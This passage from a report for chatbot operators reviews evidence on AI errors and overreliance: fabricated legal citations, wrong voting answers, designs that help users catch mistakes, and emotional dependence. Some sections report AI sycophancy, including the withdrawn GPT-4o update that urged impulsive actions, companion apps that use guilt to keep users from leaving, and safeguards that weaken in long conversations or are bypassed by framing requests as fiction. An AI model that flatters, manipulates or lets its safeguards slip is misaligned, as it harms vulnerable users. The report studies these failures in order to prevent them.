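Neither count includes fabrications that nobody noticed. Sobel, Liu and Park looked for those in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). One reason they give is that humans are bad at citation too. Invented cases may be rare compared with ordinary errors, or hard to distinguish from them. Either way, an invalid citation does not prove that someone used AI.

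Looking up each case before filing would prevent most of these incidents. But Hicks reports that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. They may not know how to look up a case or that they need to. Lawyers do know, but some may trust specialised legal tools too much. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time even though they retrieve real documents. Charlotin's database includes lawyers who used two such tools, CoCounsel and Lexis+ Protégé, and were ordered by courts to pay $1,001 and $2,500.

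Software can do some of the checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether AI systems could find them. GPT-5 caught 82.8% of the errors when it could search legal databases and the web, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*. GPT-5 found every nonexistent case but missed some misquotations and some misrepresentations of real cases, about one in six of each. If models now invent fewer cases, a growing share of their errors may be of these subtler kinds, which a quick lookup will not reveal.

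Invented cases sometimes go unnoticed until after a decision has relied on them. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State* over fabricated and misrepresented cases, which Charlotin attributes to both the prosecutor and the judge. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities. The parties in both matters had to go through further proceedings.

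### Voting information

Chatbots can also mislead people about rules and deadlines, as Air Canada's did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. A voter who receives the wrong deadline may discover the mistake only after the real deadline has passed. The American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested for this risk before the November 2026 midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), written by the nonprofit's founder, presents the results.

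The researchers put questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google Search features that write AI answers. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. The lower figure is the better guide to harm because an answer can contain an error that would not stop anyone from voting.

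A third of Claude's answers to the voting questions were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors across all the questions, including those about candidates.

The results of such tests can depend on how the testers reach a model. In an earlier test of election answers, Proof News used developer interfaces, which other companies use to build the models into their own products. *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that two companies objected, saying this was why the testers had not seen their election safeguards at work. The objection is fair if the claim is about what ordinary chatbot users see. But people also ask questions through those other companies' products, where a missing safeguard cannot protect them, so an operator should test both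 the chatbot and the developer interface.

A model's training data ends at a certain date, so unless the model searches the web, it may give voters the rules for an earlier election. Anthropic says in an update on its election safeguards that it used more than 600 prompts to test whether questions about the midterms triggered a web search. If the search fails or doesn't happen, a link to the state's official election website can still lead the voter to the right date. In tests by the States United Democracy Center, ChatGPT and Google AI directed voters to those websites less than half the time.

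An operator could make its chatbot decline all voting questions, but then voters would also lose the correct answers. Spanish speakers already go without an answer more often than English speakers. In Gardner's results, 32% of responses to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Error rates from different tests are hard to compare. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Gardner reports a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all questions. The tests covered different chatbots and used different questions, so the gap does not mean that chatbots improved between May and October. Neither figure measures how many voters believed a wrong answer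 or missed a deadline because of one.

### Where an operator should look first

An operator with limited staff can set priorities by asking how much harm one accepted error could do, whether anyone could undo it and whether someone would notice it in time. The table lists the settings in a suggested order, from most to least urgent. The order is a judgement because the evidence from different settings has no common scale.

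| Setting | Worst likely harm | Can it be undone? | Will someone notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Injury or death | Often not | Often not, especially at home |
| Malicious packages | Stolen data, and attacks on the software's users | Only partly, because nobody can recall stolen data | Unlikely without a check before installation |
| Agent actions approved by habit | Lost data or money, depending on the agent's permissions | Sometimes, with a backup or refund | Often only afterwards |
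| Insecure code | Stolen data | Yes, until an attacker uses the flaw | Only with a review or scan |
| Voting information | A lost vote | Not after the polls close | Yes, if the voter checks the official website |
| Court citations | A wrong ruling | Usually, at some expense | Usually for invented cases, less often for misquotations |

An answer that an attacker has altered belongs in the same category as other errors on its subject. A planted medical claim is as urgent as any other medical error, and probably harder to notice, because the attacker wants people to believe it.

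Fabricated court citations come last, despite their publicity. They attract attention partly because anyone can look up a case and find that it does not exist, which also makes the error easier to correct. Medical errors at home leave no comparable public record, so an operator that waits for complaints or press reports may hear about them last.

The order also depends on what people use the service for. A company that sells only to law firms should start with citations. The operator of a general chatbot can start by having clinicians review a sample of its medical answers and by finding out which of its agents can delete data or spend money without a second person's approval.

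## Designing a service so that users check what matters

An operator can make its service produce fewer wrong answers, or it can help users reject the ones that remain. It should start by reducing wrong answers, because that protects even users who never check anything.

### Producing fewer wrong answers

With retrieval, software searches a set of trusted documents for passages that match the user's question and adds them to the model's input. A hotel's chatbot can then base its answers on the hotel's current cancellation rules instead of its training data.

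Retrieval can go wrong when the search returns last year's rules or the model misreads the current ones. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested used retrieval and still hallucinated, although Blanchard and colleagues say that retrieval can ground answers in verified information "when properly designed". An operator also has to keep paying someone to remove outdated documents and resolve contradictions among the rest.

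A service can also decline to answer when its answer is too likely to be wrong. The acceptable chance of error depends on how much a right answer helps and how much a wrong one harms. Suppose a right answer saves the user one hour and a wrong one wastes ten. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, answering saves *p* hours and wastes 10 × (1 − *p*) hours on average. The service should therefore answer only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%.

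The difficulty is estimating *p*. Farquhar and colleagues, whose work Blanchard and colleagues single out, developed a method that needs no outside reference. It puts the same question to the model several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A model that gives three different refund deadlines is probably guessing. But a model given an outdated policy may repeat the same wrong deadline every time, which this method would miss. Asking repeatedly also makes each answer more expensive.

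When a service declines questions it is unsure about, users lose some right answers. Suppose a service that makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers starts declining the 100 questions it is least sure about, 30 of which it would have answered wrongly. It avoids 60% of its errors, but users lose 70 right answers.

Human review, in which an employee checks an answer before the user sees it, is the most expensive of these measures. At three minutes an answer, one person can check about 150 a day, so a busy operator has to save review for the answers that could do the most harm. Reviewers can also overrely on the AI. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients after completing a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors could consult ChatGPT, but the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic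 reasoning.

### Sources and explanations

An operator can influence how users respond to an answer by choosing what to show with it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI that was right half the time. The answer came with an explanation, three links to real and relevant sources, both, or neither.

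| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations can make any answer seem complete, and they increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which an accurate source will contradict.

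The 308 people clicked on at least one source link in only about a quarter of cases, though, and 189 of them never clicked at all. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

Sources alone led people to accept the fewest errors, but adding an explanation may work better when the model is accurate. If the rates in the table applied to a model that is 95% accurate, 1,000 users would make about 713 right decisions with sources alone and 771 with sources and an explanation. They would also accept about four more wrong answers with the explanation. By this estimate, the explanation is worth adding unless accepting a wrong answer does more than 14 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Users may well respond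 differently to a model that is seldom wrong.

Some explanations unintentionally helped people notice wrong answers. In three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, the AI contradicted itself. For example, it claimed that Brazil has over two-thirds of the continent's people, then gave figures that make it about half. People agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The two sets covered different questions, which may account for some of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight such contradictions.

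People are much more likely to read evidence if it is already in front of them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims each, with an AI's verdict on whether each claim was true. For each claim, participants could open two documents on the same screen before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

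Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. That gap is much wider than the one Kim and colleagues found, but every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents contributed. Participants also had to judge the AI, which ordinary users seldom set out to do.

Explanations made people less likely to read the evidence. In the group without them, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. An operator that wants to offer both explanations and sources could put the sources on top, as Kim and colleagues suggest.

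Chatbots often mention evidence without providing it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers. Among the answers that made a claim or recommendation a user could check, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Some links that users saw may be missing from the saved conversations. Even so, a phrase such as "according to official guidance" makes an answer sound authoritative without giving the user anything to check. An operator can have software detect such phrases and require a source for each one.

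### Uncertainty and highlighting

A service can also show users the model's confidence in each answer. Warren and colleagues showed a certainty score with each verdict, and participants used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. The researchers had made the scores unrelated to whether the verdicts were right, so following them did not help participants. An operator should test its scores before displaying them, to check that answers marked 90% certain are right about 90% of the time. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence, users' confidence came closer to the model's real accuracy.

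In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users were slightly more likely to respond to expressed uncertainty by asking for confirmation or evidence than by disputing the answer. When users were seeking information, refusals were more closely associated with disputes. These are only correlations, but they give an operator some reason to tell users why the service can't answer and who can.

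Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three interventions in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the advice alone, and a second saw it with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, and a fourth saw advice that led up to an answer without stating it.

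The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Advice | Followed wrong advice | Ignored right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With highlighting | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer unstated | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and leaving answers unstated clearly reduced overreliance. People also seemed to ignore more right advice, but this could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice, and only on the logic questions.

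None of the three improved that balance on the jar task. When the advice left out the answer, the share of people who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who failed to move towards good advice rose from 9% to 33%. People had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many apparently decided it wasn't worth the effort. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who saw plain advice.

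Another problem with highlighting improbable words is that they may still be correct. For example, a model may give "sofa" a low probability because "couch" would also be right. Participants who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw plain advice. An operator could instead highlight claims that software has failed to find in the source documents, which would be closer to what users need to know.

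### Warnings

General warnings are easy to add, but there is little evidence that they work. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to diagnose three written cases. They then gave each student advice, attributed to ChatGPT, favouring a different diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the standard warning and 15.3% without it.

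However, the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice was not plainly wrong, and a student who switched had not necessarily made a mistake. The students also followed so little of the advice that there was little overreliance for a warning to prevent.

More explicit warnings can change people's opinion of a chatbot without making them less influenced by it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. When the banner added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, people trusted it slightly less and considered it less objective. But they remained about as convinced that they had been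 right, and were no more willing to repair the relationship. The experiment could have missed a small effect on how right people felt.

Warnings about known weak spots look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Cabrera and colleagues described where an AI system tends to fail, people found more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three domains. An operator can find weak spots by auditing answers, but it has to repeat the audit whenever the model changes, because an outdated warning would send users to check the wrong answers.

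### Friction

Friction is any step that makes accepting an answer slower. For example, a service might ask users for their own answer before it shows the AI's, so that they can compare the two. Bo and colleagues had all their participants do this, including the group that saw plain advice, so their experiment can't show how much it helps.

Another approach is to ask the user a question about the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people using AI for writing tasks. Before reviewing a draft, some participants had to identify assumptions in the AI's plan for it, and others had to consider what would happen if a step in the plan changed. Those asked about assumptions overrelied less than those asked what-if questions, but participants considered the what-if questions more helpful.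 Asking both kinds seemed to bring no extra benefit. Because the clear difference in overreliance was between the two kinds of question, the experiment is better evidence about which kind to ask than about whether to ask one at all.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which the steps that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating. An operator that chooses a design by user ratings may therefore reject the most effective one.

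### Why caution alone costs right answers

Most of these interventions reduce overreliance by making people more cautious about every answer. If right and wrong answers seem equally plausible, more cautious users will reject more of both, and when the model is accurate, most of the extra answers they reject will be right. For example, if a warning makes users reject an extra 100 of every 1,000 answers from a model that is 95% accurate, they will reject 95 more right answers to catch five more wrong ones.

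To improve on this, an intervention has to help users tell wrong answers from right ones. Suppose an operator flags doubtful answers, marking 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. In the same 1,000 answers, it would mark 30 wrong answers and about 48 right ones. A user who checks only the marked answers can catch 30 errors with about 78 checks. Checking all 1,000 could catch all 50 errors.

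An accurate source or a well-chosen warning about a weak spot provides this kind of information, but a banner above every answer does not. The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested may have worked on the logic questions because it prompted people to think again, and the questions contained everything they needed to judge the advice. But a customer who asks about a shop's refund deadline can't work out the answer by thinking harder.

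### Example: a refund assistant

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers 20,000 refund questions a month (the figures are invented). An audit finds that 4% of its answers are wrong, and a test finds that customers accept 80% of the wrong ones. Customers therefore make 640 bad decisions a month, such as throwing away a faulty kettle that the shop would have refunded. The shop sets a target of no more than 100. Customers who doubt a right answer will often contact the shop to confirm it, so the shop also limits any rise in underreliance to two percentage points.

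The shop starts by reducing errors. The assistant retrieves the current refund policy and the customer's order, and ordinary software calculates the deadline. If no rule covers the case, or two rules conflict, the assistant passes the question to an employee. Employees also review any answer that would deny a refund of more than $200, and they read the policy and the order before they see the assistant's draft. If these measures reduce errors to 1% of answers, or 200 a month, the shop will meet its target as long as customers accept no more than half of the wrong answers.

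Next, the shop has the assistant quote the policy sentence it applied below each answer and list the facts it used, such as "Delivered 3 March, return by 2 April". A customer whose parcel came on 10 March can quickly spot that mistake, but would probably not open a link to a 12-page policy. The audit found that many of the remaining errors concerned gifts, so the assistant adds a specific warning to answers about gifts. It asks customers to confirm the facts only before a step they can't easily undo, such as giving up a claim, because people would soon click without reading if it asked every time.

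The shop tests the new design by planting errors. It should not do this to real customers, who could lose money, so it recruits 400 testers, gives them fictional orders and randomly assigns half the testers to each design, old or new. In the experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (2026), each participant received one answer that met the stated requirements and two that each broke one of them. Planting only one violation per wrong answer shows which error a person missed. The shop uses a smaller share of wrong answers than the experiment did, two in ten, so that testers have less reason to be suspicious and it can also measure underreliance.

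In one of the two wrong answers, the assistant quotes the correct rule but draws the wrong conclusion from it. In the other, it quotes an outdated rule that supports the wrong answer. The quoted sentence can help customers catch the first error but not the second, so the shop looks at the results for each error separately. For each answer, testers say whether they doubt it and choose to act on it or contact the shop.

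Suppose testers with the new design accept 40% of the wrong answers. With 400 responses to wrong answers, the margin of error is about five percentage points, or up to seven if testers tend to treat both wrong answers alike, so the shop can be fairly confident that the rate is below 50%. Suppose underreliance also rises from 5% to 6%. The margin of error on that change is at least 1.6 points, so the true increase could be over the limit, and the shop needs more testers to find out.

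The shop also has to audit the answers that real customers receive. If experienced employees check 1,000 of them and find ten errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. With customers accepting 40% of the errors, that means between 40 and 144 bad decisions a month, so the shop can't yet say it has met its target. It can check several thousand more answers, or reduce the error rate further until the result is clearly within the target.

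The shop should also plant errors in some of the drafts its employees review, and remove any they miss before the answers go out. It should repeat the customer test after a few months. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer, and the same could happen to the warning about gifts.

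## Protecting users who depend on a chatbot

Dependence on a chatbot can harm a user even if every answer is accurate, for instance by taking the place of friends. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night because he is lonely may care more about how the answers make him feel than about whether they are right, and a link to a source won't protect him. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measured emotional dependence by how distressed people felt when separated from a chatbot and how much they felt they needed it.

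Some users of general-purpose chatbots depend on them too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults in which a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them used general-purpose services such as ChatGPT rather than companionship apps.

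### How reliance becomes dependence

A chatbot is available at any hour, night after night, and seldom criticises. Its sympathetic replies make it easier for a person to confide in it again. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users who expressed dependence after a series of such exchanges. One told the AI how sad it was to be venting to a machine because they had no one else to talk to.

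Some companion apps pressure users to stay. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that messaged them first and claimed to have needs of their own. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which answered users' goodbyes with manipulative tactics such as guilt appeals. These tactics increased engagement, so a company that judges its product by time spent has a reason to keep them.

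Kirk and colleagues tested several of these features in a trial. They adjusted the internal calculations of an open-weight model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which meant it expressed emotion, made personal disclosures and showed an interest in the user. The 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions left people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than the colder versions did. They were also 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, and enjoyment faded more than attachment did.

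Twenty-three percent of participants became sadder at the end of conversations while liking the AI less. The researchers treat this pattern as a sign of dependence forming, but it is not a clinical diagnosis. The relationship-seeking versions of the AI produced about one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics. Most of the 23% would therefore probably have shown the pattern with a colder model too.

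Giving the model access to past chats had little effect on most outcomes, although years of shared history might have more effect than four weeks. The model's warmth mattered more. Users became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model, so an operator that tones down a very effusive chatbot could make users more attached to it.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

A chatbot that keeps agreeing with a user is pleasant to return to. This sycophancy can arise when a developer trains a model on users' approval. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Suppose a man writes that he has stopped speaking to his sister over a small debt. He may give a thumbs-up to praise for his firmness and a thumbs-down to a question about how she sees it. If his ratings count towards the score, training will favour praise.

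OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this change, combined with others, weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

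Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company launched it. More of these ratings would not have helped, because the users were rating the quality that made the model unsafe. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. An operator can run a simple test by describing the same quarrel from each person's side and checking whether the model always supports whoever is asking.

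Other models had the same problem as GPT-4o. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of Reddit posts where the community had decided the writer was in the wrong.

In one experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic version felt 25% more in the right than those who used a non-sycophantic one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In a separate experiment with written scenarios, a warmer tone did not significantly change how right people felt, so changing the tone alone is unlikely to fix the problem. In an earlier version of the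 paper (2025), the researchers also report that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often, which may be how these answers discourage users from apologizing.

"Dependence" in the title overstates the findings. Each participant had one conversation and said whether they would come back, so the experiments show only a preference that could lead to dependence.

### Warmth and wrong answers

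Training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models on answers rewritten in a warmer style. The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often, and 11.9 points more often when the user expressed sadness. They were also about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. When the researchers retrained three of the models on colder answers, accuracy mostly held up or improved, which suggests that the warmth, rather than the retraining itself, caused the additional errors.

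Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so an operator that relied on those tests would have missed the problem. An operator can check for it by adding a sentence such as "I'm feeling really low today" to its test questions and seeing whether the answers get worse.

A chatbot's warmth may also make people more likely to agree with its wrong answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult questions, a chatbot that was right half the time and a button for searching the web. Some participants got a chatbot that wrote plainly, while others got a warm one that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot, although the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to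 almost four times the odds.

Yazan and colleagues found no sign that a chatbot's warmth changed whether people checked its answers. That depended mostly on the person. For all six questions, 82 participants visited ordinary websites, while 63 visited none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. A plainer tone might reduce agreement with errors, but it probably won't get people who never check answers to start.

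Presenting a chatbot as a companion seems to change people's beliefs more than their reliance. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people short videos that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. In both experiments, with 470 and 604 people, the companion video led viewers to attribute more mental capacities to LLMs, such as having intentions.

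The second experiment also tested reliance on factual answers. Participants agreed with 76.6% of the AI's answers after the companion video and 75.8% after no video, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the machine video agreed with fewer self-contradictory answers. Marketing a chatbot as a friend may therefore encourage users to think it has feelings without making them more likely to accept its factual answers. The experiment did not test whether participants would follow the AI's advice on personal matters such as marriage.

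### Benefits, and the difficulty of showing harm

Many users say that their relationships with chatbots help them. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reviews interviews in which users of Replika, a companion app, reported emotional support and a sense of being understood. It also cites a survey that linked attachment to both greater wellbeing and a less clear sense of self.

The trials have found less benefit. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions slightly improved people's mood after a conversation, but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health after a month. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but about the same as people who had used the AI only once. The main harm may be the loss of time that people could have spent on something better. Companions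 are not necessarily more habit-forming than other pastimes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

Heavy chatbot use is associated with worse outcomes, but the cause is unclear. Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to use it, and people may talk to a chatbot more when their week is going badly. The study also had no control group without a chatbot.

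The cause of one person's crisis, a central question in the lawsuits over users' deaths, is even harder to establish. A controlled experiment can show that a feature raises the average risk, but a particular user may have turned to the chatbot because she was already in despair. Her conversation is better evidence than the hours she spent on it, because it shows whether the chatbot encouraged a suicide plan or urged her to get help.

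### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of users show signs of distress in a given week:

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Users per million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 |
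| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 |

The groups overlap. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* gives a figure of 500 million users a week, and 0.15% of that is 750,000 people. Any service with so many users will have some who are suicidal, so these figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, but an operator of that size still needs a way to respond.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. An average across all users could therefore look healthy even if a few were in serious distress.

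Rare problems are hard to detect accurately. Suppose an operator screens a million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk, with software that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about one flag in eight will be right. That is accurate enough for showing a helpline number, which barely inconveniences a user who doesn't need it, but not for automatically calling a parent or the police.

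### When a distressed user gets round the safeguards

The same user can both rely too heavily on a chatbot and try to jailbreak it. A distressed user may trust the chatbot's sympathy and still try to get self-harm information it is meant to withhold, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. Unlike most jailbreakers, this user is the likely victim. Banning the account may stop the conversation, but it removes a chance to direct the person to help.

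A model that judges each message separately can miss that a user is at risk, because a novelist might ask the same question. Earlier messages may show the difference. OpenAI says in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that an ordinary-looking request can mean something very different after signs of distress, which may appear in a separate chat. The company now has a model write short, temporary "safety summaries" of serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can take into account later.

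OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that it should have withheld. The people who talk to a chatbot longest may be those who depend on it most, so this degradation could affect the users who most need protection. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers had let some harmful material through by underestimating its severity.

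### Testing long conversations

An operator should test whole conversations, since even a small failure rate per message can make a failure likely over a long conversation. If a model handles each risky message safely 99% of the time and the failures are independent, a conversation with 100 such messages has a 63% chance of at least one failure. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, but the risk this implies depends on whether the figure counts answers or conversations.

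In May 2026 the company reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. It did not give the starting rate, so the rise could have been, for example, from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Its testers found no meaningful loss of quality in everyday chats, which matters because people would stop using a chatbot that treated every sad remark as an emergency.

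### Crisis referral and breaks

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to point users who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 line in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the company's automated graders rated 91% of the October 2025 model's answers acceptable, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the topics they rated.

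The results also depend heavily on the test. In August 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the mid-August version of GPT-5 scored only 0.507 out of 1 on a new test of emotional reliance, and the October version scored 0.976. The August version could have improved on GPT-4o and still failed about half of the hardest cases.

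All these scores rate what the chatbot wrote and don't measure whether a user called the helpline or was safer the next day. An operator could at least count how many people open the helpline link and, with their consent, ask some of them later whether they reached anyone.

ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. This feature is easy to add and fairly harmless, but OpenAI's announcements give no evidence that it reduces dependence. If someone keeps talking because they are lonely, a reminder to stop won't make them less lonely. OpenAI also trains the model to encourage contact with other people, which at least addresses that cause. Companion apps can start by letting users say goodbye without trying to talk them out of leaving.

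### Protecting minors

Some protections depend on knowing which users are children. Users can lie about their date of birth, so an operator may estimate age from how an account behaves. Suppose 100,000 of a million users are minors, and the software correctly identifies 90% of them but wrongly classifies 5% of adults as minors. It will miss 10,000 minors and restrict 45,000 adults. A stricter setting would catch more minors but also restrict more adults. The restricted adults will want a way to prove their age, which may mean handing over an identity document.

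An operator can reduce the damage from such mistakes with cautious default settings. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it blocked harmful answers more strongly for minors and for people who weren't logged in, whose age it is less likely to know.

For minors, an operator can switch off features that encourage attachment, such as romantic role-play, claims to have feelings and unprompted messages. Laws on companion chatbots may also require some of these limits. The trial by Kirk and colleagues indirectly supports them, since relationship-seeking behaviour by the AI increased attachment, but all its participants were adults. A teenager who loses these features may move to a service with fewer safeguards.

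In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would introduce parental controls and was considering letting teenagers name a trusted emergency contact, with their parents' oversight. These were plans, so there were no results to report. An alert to a parent could bring help quickly, but a false one could expose a private conversation, and some teenagers are in distress because of their parents. Alerting a contact chosen in advance, who need not be a parent, would avoid part of that problem. An operator could ask trained staff to review each alert before sending it, provided they can do so within minutes.

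### Withdrawing a familiar model

Making a chatbot safer can upset the people who depend on it. Kirk and colleagues mention reports of distress when companion services had outages or changed. In their trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. When offered a chance to say goodbye to the AI, 44% of participants did so, though it required extra time. Among those who had used the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% of those who had used the other versions.

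OpenAI could withdraw the April 2025 update quickly because people had used it for only a few days. Replacing a model that someone has confided in for a year needs more care. If the model isn't dangerous, the operator can announce the change weeks ahead, let users save their conversations, and keep the old model available alongside the new one for a time. If it is encouraging people to harm themselves, the operator should replace it at once, explain why, and show users where they can talk to a person that day.

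## Why safeguards can be bypassed

Refusal training gives a language model only a tendency to refuse harmful requests, so some get through. Researchers have several overlapping explanations, but none is complete. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons as insufficiently understood.

### Being helpful competes with refusing

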